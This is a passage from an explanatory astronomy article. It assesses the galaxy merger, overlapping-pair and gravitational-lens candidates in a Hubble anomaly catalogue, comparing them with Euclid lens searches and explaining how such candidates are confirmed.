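Of the 1,339 objects on the list, O'Ryan classified 629 as mergers, and the literature search found no match for 417 of them. Another 39 objects, 13 of them without a match, are overlapping pairs, in which one galaxy lies far behind another and only appears to touch it. The two classes can look similar in a small grey image, but astronomers use mergers to study how galaxies grow and overlapping pairs to measure dust.

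O'Ryan and Gómez define a merger broadly, as any system of galaxies disturbing each other through gravity. They count systems, so a pair in one cutout is a single entry. Many entries show only one galaxy, so distorted that O'Ryan judged it to be in the final stages of a merger or just past one.

### How a merger unfolds

Two galaxies rarely merge the first time they meet. As they pass, each pulls harder on the near side of the other than on the far side, which stretches both disks. Some stars form a bridge between the galaxies, and others trail away in long tails. A head-on collision through the centre of a disk can produce a ring instead. The galaxies also slow down because they lose some of their kinetic energy to the stars and dark matter they pass through. This effect, called dynamical friction, brings them back for another, usually closer, pass.

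Eventually the two galaxies merge into one. According to *Mergers of galaxies* (Kaviraj, 2025), gravity within the system changes so quickly at this stage that it scrambles the stars' orbits. Spiral arms disappear, material moves towards the centre, and the remnant often looks like an elliptical galaxy, although a remnant with plenty of gas left can grow a new disk. Tails may still surround the remnant, along with streams of stars torn from the smaller galaxy. If the smaller galaxy fell almost straight in, its stars swing back and forth through the centre and pile up at the far ends of their orbits, forming sharp-edged shells that can last several billion years.

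These effects are strongest in a major merger, in which the smaller galaxy has at least a quarter of the larger one's stellar mass. In one simulation that Kaviraj shows, two disk galaxies merge into a single smooth galaxy over about a billion years.

O'Ryan and Gómez relied on tidal features to identify mergers, so they could recognise few pairs that had not yet passed each other. They describe their search as mainly sensitive to "late-stage" mergers, meaning those after the first passage. Many of these pairs may still be hundreds of millions of years from coalescing.

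The search is also less sensitive to older mergers, because their tails fade some time after the galaxies coalesce. *Beyond the Merger-Quasar-Quench Paradigm I* (2026) puts this fading at roughly a billion years after coalescence, while *The connection between galaxy mergers, star formation and AGN activity* (2025) allows up to two billion years in deep images from the Subaru telescope. Deep images help because tidal features contribute only a few percent of a system's light. Kaviraj shows nearby galaxies whose tails are nearly invisible in standard survey images but obvious in images that reach about six times fainter. The Hubble cutouts showed faint outskirts poorly, so the search probably missed many older remnants.

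### Telling a merger from a chance pair

In a single image, distortion is the best evidence that two galaxies are interacting. If a bridge joins them, or both have tails, they have probably passed close to each other. Two undisturbed galaxies side by side could be approaching their first encounter or just lined up by chance. O'Ryan and Gómez class a pair as overlapping if the disks cross in the image but show little distortion, so a merger that has barely begun could end up in that class. A chance overlap could also be mistaken for a merger if a third galaxy has distorted the nearer of the two.

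Spectra of both galaxies help to settle the matter. Astronomers convert the difference between the two redshifts, Δz, into a difference in velocity:

Δv = cΔz / (1 + z)

Here c is the speed of light. For galaxies at redshifts of 0.500 and 0.502, Δv is about 400 kilometres per second, which is reasonable for two galaxies falling together. For redshifts of 0.500 and 0.510, it is 2,000 kilometres per second, too fast for an ordinary pair to stay together. A difference that large more likely comes from the expansion of the universe, in which case the galaxies are about 70 million light-years apart.

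Kaviraj reports that about 90 percent of close pairs are likely to merge within roughly a billion years. A close pair here means two galaxies less than 20 to 30 kiloparsecs apart on the sky (65,000 to 100,000 light-years), with velocities that differ by less than about 500 kilometres per second. The Hubble cutouts are about the right size to show such pairs. At a redshift of 0.5, a cutout spans about 150,000 light-years, so it includes companions up to 75,000 light-years to either side of the central galaxy.

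However, most of the galaxies have no spectra, and the rougher redshift estimates from images are little help. In *Constraining the major merger history of z∼3-9 galaxies using JADES*, Puskás, Tacchella and colleagues (2025) equate the usual tolerance for such estimates with about 3,000 kilometres per second, six times the velocity limit for a close pair.

Because clumps of young stars can make a single galaxy look like a merger, O'Ryan and Gómez also checked whether the disk was disturbed. They took more than one extra core as a sign of a clumpy galaxy, especially if the bright spots lay along spiral arms, which they expected a merger to have destroyed. That expectation holds best for advanced mergers, since the Whirlpool galaxy has conspicuous spiral arms even though a companion is disturbing it. One false positive apparently arose because a loosely wound spiral arm resembled a tidal tail.

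### How often merger labels are wrong

*Performance of morphological classifiers for galaxy mergers compared to current machine learning* (Cotter, Pearson and colleagues, 2026) compared simple measurements of a galaxy's light with six machine-learning methods. Nobody can watch a real merger finish, so the comparison relied mainly on images made from simulations, where the outcome is known. The measurements included the Gini coefficient, which describes how unevenly the light is shared among the pixels, and M20, which describes how far the brightest fifth of the light spreads from the centre. Galaxies with an unusually high Gini coefficient for their M20 counted as mergers.

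In a test set that was half mergers, 69.5 percent of the galaxies selected by this rule were real mergers, but the rule found only 36 percent of the mergers. The machine-learning methods were slightly more precise, with a median of about 73 percent, and found far more of the mergers, with a median of 69 percent. The simple rule did worst around and after coalescence, misclassifying more than 90 percent of the galaxies at those stages as ordinary galaxies.

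Human experts also make mistakes when classifying mergers. *Vision-Language Model Ensembles Achieve Human-Expert Accuracy for Galaxy Merger Classification* (Chiaberge, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) compared a group of small AI models with 14 experts from an earlier study, using 41 simulated galaxies. Of the galaxies each group classified with confidence, the experts got 85 percent right and the models 83 percent. Five of the experts' six mistakes were isolated galaxies they had labelled as mergers, but the sample is too small to show that experts generally over-report mergers. The images combined three filters, so they contained colour information that O'Ryan did not have.

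Networks also tend to do worse on unfamiliar data. Chiaberge and colleagues cite one that was 91.5 percent accurate on images from the survey it was trained on, but 53 percent accurate on simulated images, barely better than chance. Deeper images may help a little. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for classifying galaxy mergers* (2026), a network reached 65 to 67 percent accuracy on simulated images as deep as those expected from the Rubin Observatory. Training it on only the faint features raised this to between 67 and 70 percent.

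The 629 Hubble mergers came from the very top of the ranking and should include many obvious cases, so their error rate may be quite different. The 417 without references in the literature still need redshifts or deeper images to confirm them.

### Merger rates and the growth of galaxies

Counting mergers in images gives the fraction of galaxies that are merging at one time. To find out how often galaxies merge, astronomers divide that fraction, f, by the time T for which a merger stays recognisable:

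R = f / T

If 5 percent of galaxies look like mergers and each merger stays visible for 0.5 billion years, the rate is 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1 mergers per galaxy per billion years. Doubling the visibility time halves the rate. Astronomers have to estimate that time from simulations, and it depends on the method they use to recognise mergers, so it adds a lot of uncertainty. They cannot use the Hubble list to measure the fraction of galaxies that look like mergers, because it contains only the highest-ranked images from an uneven archive.

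According to Kaviraj, less than 10 percent of massive galaxies in the nearby universe are in major mergers. This fraction grows with redshift roughly as (1 + z)^m, with m usually between 2 and 4. If m is 3, the fraction at z = 1 is eight times the present one. A typical massive galaxy has had about one major merger since z = 3, a period covering more than 80 percent of the universe's history.

The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) has extended these counts to much earlier times. Calabrò, Pentericci and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the role of mergers in galaxy assembly in the early Universe*, examined 1,233 galaxies with spectra at redshifts between 5 and 14. Their strictest test for distortion identified about 5 percent as major mergers, the same fraction as in the example above. But they estimate that such distortions stayed visible for only 10 to 30 million years in the early universe,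 which gives a rate of about 2 major mergers per galaxy per billion years, 20 times the rate in the example.

Counting close pairs gives much larger fractions, partly because a pair stays recognisable for longer than a distortion does. *The JWST Emission Line Survey (JELS)* (2025) reports that 43 ± 11 percent of its star-forming galaxies at redshift 6.1 are in close pairs. Using JADES, a deep JWST survey, Puskás and colleagues found that the pair fraction peaks at a redshift of 5 to 6 and then falls, while the merger rate levels off. Calabrò and colleagues say that their merger rate agrees with rates from pair counts, so the fractions differ much more than the rates.

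Researchers agree less about how much mergers added to early galaxies. Calabrò and colleagues attribute 5 to 10 percent of the growth in stellar mass to mergers, and Puskás and colleagues 5 to 14 percent. Another JWST team, which Calabrò and colleagues cite, estimated about half. The models and simulations in *Mergers may not be the main channel for galaxy stellar mass growth* (2026) support a smaller role for mergers at redshifts above about 5. If the lower figures are right, early galaxies grew mostly by turning their own gas into stars.

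Even today, merging directly accounts for only about a third of the stellar mass in massive galaxies, according to Kaviraj. It has had a larger effect on their shapes. In one large simulation, mergers in which the smaller galaxy had at least a tenth of the larger one's mass caused essentially all the change from rotating disks to the smooth, massive galaxies seen nearby.

### Bursts and shutdowns of star formation

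During a close passage, gravity slows the gas in a galaxy's disk. The gas then falls towards the centre and can form stars quickly. Kaviraj reports that the star formation rate is about 1.25 times normal in nearby pairs about 260,000 light-years apart. It rises to 2.5 times normal in pairs closer than 65,000 light-years and to up to 3.5 times normal in recently merged galaxies.

The effect seems weaker in the early universe, though measurements disagree. Calabrò and colleagues found that mergers at redshifts above 5 form stars 1.8 times as fast as isolated galaxies of similar mass. *Mergers lighting the early Universe* (2025) reports a modest increase, which Calabrò and colleagues quote as 12 percent for pairs within 65,000 light-years of each other. They also cite a study that found no increase in star formation in pairs. The difference may come partly from timing, because galaxies with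 obvious distortions are usually further into a merger than galaxies that are merely close together.

*Galaxy Mergers in UNIONS* (2026) describes how networks trained on simulations can now estimate the time since coalescence from a galaxy's appearance. *Galaxy evolution in the post-merger regime. IV* (2025) used such estimates and found that star formation peaks around coalescence and returns to normal about a billion years later. Simulations are less consistent. *The AGORA High-resolution Galaxy Simulations Comparison Project. IX* (2026) compared simulations of a major merger in nine different codes. In some, star formation peaked soon after the first passage, and in two it peaked 0.5 to 0.7 billion years after coalescence. In three others it was still rising 1.5 billion years after coalescence. This merger took place at a redshift of about 4.5, when fresh gas was plentiful, so it may be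 a poor guide to nearby mergers.

A merger can also help end star formation by using up the gas. *Spatially resolved star-formation histories of local post-starburst galaxies* (2026) reconstructs when stars formed in different parts of three nearby galaxies that recently stopped forming them. All three had a weak burst of star formation in their outer regions, followed about a billion years later by a stronger one in the centre. A merger of two gas-rich galaxies should produce this pattern, with the outer burst occurring when the galaxies first pass each other and the central one when they coalesce.

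Three galaxies are too few to show how common this is. *Beyond the Merger-Quasar-Quench Paradigm I* finds that, in the IllustrisTNG simulation, mergers are neither necessary nor sufficient to stop star formation in central galaxies, the main galaxies in their dark-matter halos.

### Feeding black holes

Gas that reaches the centre of a galaxy can also feed the black hole there and turn it into an active nucleus. In *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). First Euclid statistical study of galaxy mergers* (2025), La Marca, Wang and colleagues, including O'Ryan, looked for this effect in early data from Euclid, ESA's survey telescope. They trained a network on simulated mergers and applied it to galaxies at redshifts from 0.5 to 2. It labelled 105,037 galaxies as mergers and 254,564 as non-mergers, and left 204,082 unclassified. They compared the mergers with non-mergers of similar mass and redshift.

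Active nuclei were more common in mergers than in non-mergers, whichever method was used to find them. At redshifts below 0.9, X-ray observations revealed active nuclei in 0.24 percent of mergers and 0.11 percent of non-mergers, a ratio of 2.2. The stricter of two infrared methods gave a ratio of 4.2. Infrared light escapes through dust that blocks visible light and some X-rays, so La Marca and colleagues speculate that mergers are especially good at feeding black holes hidden by dust. Across all methods, the ratio ranges from 1.6 to 4.5 in their detailed results, although their abstract gives 2 to 6.

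At redshifts above 0.9, the network labelled 65 percent of the galaxies from the stricter infrared sample as mergers, compared with 27 percent of comparable inactive galaxies. La Marca and colleagues take the difference of 38 percentage points as a sign that mergers probably trigger fewer than half of the active nuclei in that sample.

Many of the labelled mergers may also be mistakes. In a simulated test set that was half mergers, 80 percent of the galaxies labelled as mergers were real mergers, so the network mislabelled about 17 percent of the non-mergers. At that error rate, if only one galaxy in ten were merging, most of the labelled mergers would be false. Random errors would make the excess look smaller than it is. A bright nucleus could bias the labels in either direction, so La Marca and colleagues added artificial nuclei to a fifth of the simulated galaxies.

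Other studies find a weaker connection or none. La Marca and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found no excess of mergers among active galaxies identified by X-rays. *The Stellar Morphology & Size of X-ray-selected Active Galactic Nuclei Host Galaxies* (2025) uses JWST images and finds that most such galaxies do not look like mergers, and that some have bars or spiral arms. *Mergers lighting the early Universe* reports no evidence that early mergers triggered active nuclei.

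The timing of mergers may explain part of the conflict. In *Tracing the AGN-Merger Connection* (2026), simulations of 31 galaxies show the strongest effect within about 0.5 to 1 billion years after coalescence, and little or none before it. The tidal features may have faded by the time the effect is strongest, so astronomers could mistake the galaxy for an undisturbed one. Studies of close pairs would also miss the effect, because their galaxies have not yet coalesced.

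### Measuring dust with overlapping pairs

Dust dims and reddens starlight, which makes it harder to work out how many stars a galaxy contains and how fast it is forming new ones. In an overlapping pair, astronomers can measure the dust in the nearer galaxy by how much of the farther galaxy's light it blocks. White and Keel proposed this method in 1992, according to *VLT/VIMOS Observations of an Occulting Galaxy Pair* (2013).

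Where the galaxies overlap, the measured brightness I is the light of the nearer galaxy, F, plus whatever gets through from the farther one, B:

I = F + Be^(−τ)

The optical depth, τ, describes how strongly the dust blocks light. Astronomers cannot measure F and B separately in the overlap, so they assume that each galaxy is symmetric and use the brightness at the matching point on its other side. Suppose this gives F = 40 and B = 100, in any units, and the measured brightness is 90. Subtracting F leaves 50 of the farther galaxy's 100 units, so τ is about 0.7.

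The best arrangement is a face-on spiral partly covering a smooth elliptical galaxy. *JWST's PEARLS* (2022) describes a nearly ideal example, VV 191, which astronomers observed with Hubble and JWST. Merging galaxies are poor subjects because tidal distortion breaks their symmetry. It is therefore important to measure both redshifts to check that the galaxies are too far apart to affect each other.

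Backlighting reveals dust at any temperature, whereas the infrared glow of dust depends on how warm it is. With Hubble images, the method can map dust in patches less than 100 parsecs (about 330 light-years) across, according to *What can the Occult do for you?* (2015). Images through several filters also show how much more strongly the dust blocks blue light than red. In one pair from earlier Hubble images, this difference was on average close to that for Milky Way dust, though with a lot of scatter, according to *Ground- and Space-Based Dust Observations of VV 191 Overlapping Galaxy Pair* (2024). The F814W images in the anomaly search cannot provide this comparison by themselves because they use only one filter.

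*Overlap Zoo Beta* (Butrum, Holwerda and colleagues, 2026) counts about 2,400 known pairs suitable for studying dust, only 15 of them found in Hubble images. By that count, the 13 unmatched pairs in the anomaly catalogue would be a useful addition, although O'Ryan had already set aside 221 overlapping pairs from the same archive in 2023. Some of these pairs may be unsuitable. Butrum and colleagues could keep only 765 of the 2,380 candidates that volunteers had marked as overlapping. The rest included stars in front of galaxies, groups of several galaxies, and galaxies too irregular for the symmetry assumption to work.

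## Gravitational lenses and how a candidate is confirmed

Two galaxies appear to overlap when they are roughly in line as seen from Earth. If the alignment is almost exact and the nearer galaxy is massive enough, the nearer one acts as a gravitational lens. O'Ryan and Gómez list 140 lenses around single galaxies, 86 of them without a match in the literature. They also list 39 arcs made by galaxy clusters, 20 of them without a match.

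O'Ryan and Gómez did not model or confirm any of the new lenses, which they describe as candidates that need follow-up observations or modelling. Some of the 54 referenced lenses may also be unconfirmed.

Astronomers have recently tested lens candidates on a far larger scale using the Euclid telescope. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (Lines, Holloway and colleagues, November 2026) presents 15,072 high-confidence candidates from Euclid Data Release 1, which covers about 2,000 square degrees. The paper and its companions are a good guide to what each test requires and how conclusive it can be.

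### How gravity makes arcs and rings

Mass bends light that passes near it, so light from a distant galaxy (the source) can reach us by more than one route around a massive object (the lens). We see a separate image of the source for each route. The lens also stretches the images along a circle around its centre, so a small round galaxy can look like a thin arc. If the source lies exactly behind the centre of a round lens, the arc closes into an Einstein ring.

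The angular radius of that ring is the Einstein radius, θ_E. A simple model of a galaxy, the singular isothermal sphere, has a density that falls with the square of the distance from the centre. For this model,

θ_E = 4π(σ/c)² × D_LS / D_S

Here σ is the velocity dispersion, the spread in the stars' speeds along our line of sight. This spread is larger in a more massive galaxy. The speed of light is c, D_S is the distance from us to the source, and D_LS is the distance from the lens to the source. Both are angular-diameter distances, which relate an object's true size to its apparent size in an expanding universe. The formula gives θ_E in radians, and one radian is 206,265 arcseconds.

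For a lens at a redshift of 0.5 and a source at about 1.7, D_LS/D_S is 0.6. If the lens is a massive elliptical galaxy, σ might be 250 kilometres per second, which gives an Einstein radius of about 1.1 arcseconds. The ring is 2.2 arcseconds across and fits easily inside a 7.5-arcsecond cutout.

In a large cluster, the galaxies themselves move with a dispersion σ of about 1,000 kilometres per second, which is four times as high. The Einstein radius is proportional to the square of σ, so it is 16 times as large, or about 17 arcseconds. A cutout extends only 3.75 arcseconds from its centre to each side. One centred on the middle of the cluster would miss the arc, and one centred on the arc would show a curved streak without the lens. At the same distances, a ring reaches the edge of the cutout once σ is about 465 kilometres per second, so even a group of galaxies can produce arcs too large for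 the cutout.

This is why O'Ryan and Gómez put cluster arcs in their own class. A sensible first check on any of the 20 unmatched arcs is to look for a cluster on the side the arc curves towards.

Most sources are not exactly behind the lens. If the source is off-centre by an angle β smaller than θ_E, the isothermal sphere produces two images on opposite sides of the lens, at distances of θ_E + β and θ_E − β from its centre. With θ_E = 1.1 and β = 0.3 arcseconds, they appear at 1.4 and 0.8 arcseconds. The outer image is magnified by a factor of 1 + θ_E/β, or about 4.7, and the inner one by θ_E/β − 1, or about 2.7. Astronomers call the fainter, inner image the counter-image, and the glare of the lens galaxy often hides it.

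If β is larger than θ_E, the source has only one image, slightly stretched and brightened. The source is then not strongly lensed, even though it lies behind the galaxy. Finding a counter-image is therefore one of the best ways to show that an arc comes from a strong lens.

### Spiral arms, rings and tidal tails

O'Ryan and Gómez expect the main false positives among their lenses to be spiral arms and other features that curve around a galaxy, possibly including rings of young stars and the tails left by collisions.

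A spiral arm usually joins the disk and winds outwards, while a lensed arc stays at a more constant distance from the centre and often has a counter-image on the other side. A tidal tail tends to come with a disturbed galaxy or a nearby companion. Rings of young stars are harder to rule out because they can be as round and complete as an Einstein ring. Lines and colleagues report that their least certain candidates are mostly arcs without an obvious counter-image and rings that are not clearly Einstein rings. Volunteers in the same search also flagged about 20 rings with empty centres, which more likely formed in collisions.

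Spiral arms do not rule out lensing either. Most lenses are massive elliptical galaxies, but Lines and colleagues found 1,060 candidates in which the lens appears to be a disk galaxy seen at a steep angle. A disk's arms and dust make a real arc harder to recognise, so a strict reviewer would probably reject some real lenses along with the spirals.

Looking at an image takes only seconds, so the easiest way to improve the list of 86 Hubble candidates would be to ask several more experts to look at them.

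Colour can help test a candidate if there are images through a second filter. Gravity bends all wavelengths by the same amount, so two images of one source should have the same colour, apart from any reddening by dust in the lens. If their colours clearly differ, they are probably not images of the same galaxy. The lens is usually a red elliptical galaxy and the source behind it a blue, star-forming one, so an arc that matches the colour of the central galaxy is suspect.

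Colour often fails to distinguish a gravitational lens from an ordinary spiral, because a spiral can also have a red centre with blue arms around it. Checking colour takes almost no extra work when a telescope has already taken an image in a second filter, but the Hubble search used only one filter, F814W. O'Ryan and Gómez relied partly on the difference in brightness between the arc and the galaxy, which they admit does not always work.

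### Fitting a lens model

Lens modelling tests whether a single source behind a plausible mass could produce what the telescope recorded. Nightingale, Vincken and colleagues (2026) ran this test automatically on the 15,072 Euclid candidates in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) C*.

Their software first separates the lens galaxy's light from that of the source and any neighbours. It then sets trial values for the lens's shape and mass, using an elliptical version of the isothermal model plus a term for the pull of matter outside the galaxy. It calculates the image this lens would produce of a trial source, adds the lens galaxy's light, blurs the result as the telescope would, and compares it with the real picture. It repeats this with different values until it finds the best match. Subtracting the lens galaxy's light can then reveal a counter-image,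 or show that one is missing where the model requires it.

The modelling took fewer than 250,000 processor hours, or at most 17 per candidate. At that rate, the 86 Hubble candidates would need about 1,400 processor hours, roughly a day on a computer with 64 cores. Experts also have to check the results. Nightingale and colleagues estimate that each candidate needs at least four looks of ten seconds each, which comes to 167 hours for the Euclid sample and about an hour for the 86 Hubble candidates.

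Sharper images may need more elaborate models. Nightingale and colleagues modelled each lens galaxy's light with two sets of 20 smooth components, while earlier models of Hubble images used up to six sets of 30. Even so, modelling the new candidates would have taken little work compared with making the catalogue.

A good fit does not prove that a candidate is a lens, because a flexible model can reproduce light that was never lensed. So the inspectors also checked whether the reconstructed source looked like a real galaxy. One of the best-looking Euclid candidates lacked the expected counter-image, and every inspector was unsure whether it was a lens.

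A bad fit does not rule out a lens either. Nightingale and colleagues asked inspectors why models had failed among 2,990 of the candidates. The inspectors agreed that 210 had failed. They attributed 31 percent of these failures to poor subtraction of the lens galaxy's light, 19 percent to mistakes in separating the objects in the image, and only 6 percent to the source or the mass. They could not agree on a reason for the other 44 percent. Dusty or lopsided lens galaxies caused many of the problems, so a real lens in a spiral galaxy is especially likely to fail this test.

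### Measuring two redshifts

A spectrum is the best test of whether an arc is a background galaxy or part of the nearer one, because a background galaxy must have a higher redshift. Lines and colleagues describe a tilted disk galaxy with a blue ring near its centre, which experts had graded as only a possible lens because the ring could have been made of young stars. The disk has a redshift of 0.302, but the spectrum also contains strong emission lines at a redshift of 0.731, which cannot come from the disk.

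A spectrum can also count against a promising candidate. Astronomers placed a spectrograph slit along the arc of a top-grade Euclid candidate and found emission lines at the same redshift as the central galaxy. The arc may therefore belong to that galaxy, although atmospheric blurring could have spread some of the galaxy's light into the slit.

Two different redshifts do not prove strong lensing. In another example, an elliptical-looking galaxy at a redshift of 0.258 has a faint arc beside it, and the spectrum shows a second galaxy at 0.468. There is no obvious counter-image, so the farther galaxy may lie outside the Einstein radius and be only slightly distorted. Lines and colleagues suggest that a lens model would probably settle this case. Spectra are most useful when there may be only one galaxy. Once there are clearly two, a model is most useful for testing whether one of them appears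 more than once.

Spectroscopy is the most demanding check because lensed sources are faint and each one needs time on a suitable telescope. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) measures thousands of galaxies at once through optical fibres. Its first data release contains usable redshifts for 379 Euclid candidates, but it gives the redshifts of both the lens galaxy and the source for only 20 of them. It gives only the lens galaxy's redshift for 351 and only the source's for eight.

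For the Hubble candidates, it would make sense to collect more expert opinions and any existing colour images first, then fit models, and take spectra only of the candidates that still look like lenses. An arc that might be part of a spiral galaxy would be an exception, because a spectrum could show whether it is, even if a good model could not.

### How the Euclid search graded its candidates

The Euclid search began with about 900 million detected sources. The team removed stars and galaxies too faint to show visible lensing, which left 68 million. Neural networks, volunteers and experts then narrowed these down, as described in Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*.

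In the search by Holloway and colleagues, five networks scored every image. The team had added 1,245 good candidates from a quick search of 200 square degrees to the training data, whereas AnomalyMatch was trained on 63 lenses. Training a network on its own finds can bias it towards familiar kinds of lens, a problem that also applies to the Hubble search. To measure what the networks missed, the team showed volunteers 50,000 randomly chosen images along with the high-scoring ones. O'Ryan and Gómez report no similar check for the Hubble search.

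The votes of the 6,975 volunteers counted more or less depending on how well each volunteer had done on training images. Each image started with a score of 0.0005, or about one in 2,000, and each vote changed that score. If a volunteer recognises 90 percent of lenses and wrongly accepts 5 percent of other galaxies, a vote of "lens" from that person multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.05, or 18. One such vote raises the score to about 0.9 percent, a second to 14 percent and a third to 74 percent. Holloway and colleagues do not treat these scores as true probabilities, partly because the lenses in the training images were simulated.

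Promising images went to a second round of volunteers, and the best of those went to 67 experts. Images with the highest scores went straight to the experts, so that volunteers would not reject an obvious lens by mistake. On average, ten experts graded each candidate, and Holloway and colleagues adjusted the result for how generous or strict each expert was.

| Grade | Meaning | Candidates | Successful models | Both redshifts from DESI |
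|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sure lens | 6,073 | 4,098 (67.5%) | 12 |
| B | Probable lens, needs more evidence | 8,999 | 3,882 (43.1%) | 5 |
| C | Possible lens, other explanations work too | 9,010 | Not attempted | 3 |
| X | Not a lens | 2,580 | Not attempted | None reported |

The 15,072 high-confidence candidates are those graded A or B. "Sure" describes the experts' confidence after looking at the image, not whether anyone had confirmed the lens.

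### How many of the Euclid candidates are real

The purity of a list is the share of its entries that are real lenses. Holloway and colleagues estimate that 74 percent of the images the networks sent straight to the experts received a grade of A or B, though these included only 21 percent of the good lenses. Adding the volunteers made it possible to find many more. For two of the networks, experts rejected none of the 1,000 highest-scoring images.

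These figures measure agreement with experts, and experts often disagree. When several graded the same images, some gave far more A and B grades than others. This makes the Hubble classifications look less secure, because they depend on O'Ryan's judgement alone.

The lens models offer another test of the Euclid grades. At least half the inspectors doubted that the object was a lens in only 0.4 percent of grade A cases and 4.8 percent of grade B cases. Lines and colleagues take this as a sign that grade A contains very few false lenses. They are probably right, but the inspectors came from the same lensing group as the experts who assigned the grades, so the test is not fully independent. The inspectors also failed to reach the required 75 percent agreement on 17 percent of grade A candidates and 38 percent of grade B candidates. Nightingale and colleagues report that, for many of these, the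 main difficulty was deciding whether the object was a lens.

Very few candidates have passed the two-redshift test. DESI's first release provides both redshifts for 17 of the 15,072 grade A and B candidates, about one in 900. Spectra from other telescopes would raise the number somewhat. The team has also used colours to estimate rougher redshifts for many of the lens galaxies, and 9,538 of these passed its quality checks. It has not yet attempted this for the sources.

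Many more candidates should soon be confirmed. Lines and colleagues expect a dedicated survey with the 4MOST instrument, starting in late 2026, to measure both redshifts for 10,000 lenses. That will give the first large-scale measurement of how many candidates in each grade are real.

Until then, publishing unconfirmed lens candidates is normal practice, and O'Ryan and Gómez followed it, but their new Hubble candidates come with less evidence than Euclid's. Several experts have graded each Euclid candidate in grade A or B, and there is usually a lens model that others can inspect. A new Hubble candidate has one expert's classification, a position and a small grey image.

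### What 86 more candidates add

Even if all 86 unmatched Hubble candidates were real, they would lengthen Euclid's list of grade A and B candidates by less than 0.6 percent. They would also be poorly suited to population studies of lenses, because the Hubble archive covers the sky unevenly. Lines and colleagues expect the whole Euclid survey to yield more than 100,000 good candidates, which would make the 86 an even smaller addition.

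The main advantage of the Hubble candidates is that their images are sharper than Euclid's. Hubble's mirror is twice as wide as Euclid's, and each pixel in the Hubble cutouts covers 0.05 arcseconds, compared with 0.1 for Euclid's visible-light camera. Finer detail can reveal a counter-image close to the lens galaxy, or show that an apparent arc is a string of star-forming clumps. Euclid's images have shown that some candidates from blurrier ground-based pictures are not lenses.

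Hubble should be especially useful for small lenses. Forecasts give an average Einstein radius of about 0.4 arcseconds, close to the smallest that Euclid can resolve. The successfully modelled Euclid lenses have a median Einstein radius of 0.85 arcseconds, and only 1 percent are smaller than 0.42. A ring with a radius of 0.4 arcseconds is 16 pixels across in a Hubble image but 8 in a Euclid one. With the distances used earlier, a ring this size would surround a galaxy with a velocity dispersion of about 150 kilometres per second, much less massive than a typical lens.

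O'Ryan and Gómez give no Einstein radii, so it is unclear how many of the 86 are this small. Measuring the arcs in the original Hubble images, which keep detail lost in the compressed cutouts, would quickly identify the most valuable ones.

Where Euclid and Hubble have both observed an object, Euclid can supply the infrared colours that the Hubble search lacked, and Hubble can supply a sharper view of the arc. Lines and colleagues, who include O'Ryan, cite the Hubble paper among earlier reports of lenses relevant to their search area.

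Euclid studies may be less likely to cover the 20 unmatched cluster arcs. The Euclid search used images 10 arcseconds across, designed for lensing by single galaxies, and *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) D* (2026), which estimates the lens galaxies' redshifts, leaves out lensing by groups and clusters. If an arc lies in a cluster that astronomers have already modelled, they can check whether the model predicts an arc in that position and where other images of the same background galaxy should appear.

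## What lenses reveal about dark matter and cosmic expansion

Astronomers use confirmed lenses to weigh galaxies, find clumps of dark matter that hold no stars, magnify distant objects and measure how fast the universe is expanding. Weighing a galaxy takes the least extra data, so it is the most likely use for most of the 86 new Hubble candidates, if they are real lenses. Measuring the expansion rate usually requires a lensed source whose brightness changes, and an ordinary galaxy's brightness does not.

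### Weighing a galaxy

For a roughly round lens, the Einstein radius gives the total mass inside the ring:

M = (c² / 4G) × θ_E² × D_L D_S / D_LS

Here G is the gravitational constant, D_L is the distance from us to the lens, and the other symbols are the same as before, with θ_E in radians. *Cosmology with strong gravitational lenses* (Treu 2026) gives a precision of 1 to 2 percent for a well-measured Einstein radius.

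For the massive elliptical galaxy in the earlier example, the Einstein radius of 1.1 arcseconds corresponds to about 23,000 light-years, and the mass inside it is about 320 billion Suns. If the source were at a redshift of 1 instead of 1.7, the same ring would require about 450 billion Suns. Without redshifts, astronomers can therefore measure a ring's size from a Hubble image but can only roughly estimate the mass.

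To find the mass of the dark matter, astronomers subtract the mass of the stars from the total mass. They estimate the stars' mass from the galaxy's light, but the estimate depends on the mix of stars, because small red stars add a lot of mass and very little light. In the example ring, a mix like the Milky Way's might give the stars a mass of 200 billion Suns, leaving 120 billion for dark matter. If the stars were 26 percent heavier for the same light, only 68 billion would be left.

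The figure of 26 percent comes from a real lens, NGC 6505, a nearby elliptical galaxy with a complete Einstein ring. *Euclid* (2025), the paper on its discovery, combines the lensing with the speeds of the galaxy's stars and finds that dark matter makes up only about 11 percent of the mass inside the ring, with a range of roughly 8 to 17 percent. The ring's radius is about a fifth of the half-light radius, which contains half the galaxy's light. Stars make up most of the mass that close to the centre, and dark matter's share grows farther out. For two other lens galaxies, *Discovery of a Strong-lens Galaxy Pair with the Smallest Projected Separation* (2026) gives dark matter fractions of 82 and 66 percent within the half-light radius.

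A lens with two background galaxies at different distances has two Einstein rings, which give the total mass within two radii and can help separate stars from dark matter. *A Salpeter IMF and an NFW halo* (Li, Collett and Enzi, 2026) studies such a system, J0946+1006, nicknamed the Jackpot lens. In its best model, the lens galaxy has a larger share of small stars than the Milky Way, and its dark matter follows the Navarro–Frenk–White profile, the standard shape in simulations. *Stacked strong and weak lensing united* (Fujikawa and Oguri, 2026) reaches similar conclusions for massive galaxies by combining 13 lenses with the much weaker distortions of galaxies farther from the line of sight.

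The same mix of stars may not apply everywhere. *Milky-Way-like stars in a galaxy core 8 billion years ago* (2026) reports a lighter mix in a distant lens galaxy. This also affects stellar masses in large catalogues. Lines and colleagues estimate that the typical Euclid lens galaxy has a stellar mass of about 250 billion Suns, but they assume the heavier mix throughout.

For a new Hubble candidate, the existing image may be good enough to measure the ring. Astronomers would still need the redshifts of the lens and the background galaxy to calculate the total mass, and images through several filters to estimate the mass of the stars. A spectrum good enough to measure the stars' speeds would make estimates of how much of the mass is stars and how much is dark matter much more reliable.

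### Dark clumps too small to hold stars

In the standard theory, dark matter particles moved slowly in the early universe, which is why the matter is called cold, and they affect one another only through gravity. They should gather into clumps, called halos, with masses as small as a planet's. Halos lighter than about 10 million Suns should hold no stars, so astronomers can detect them only through their gravity.

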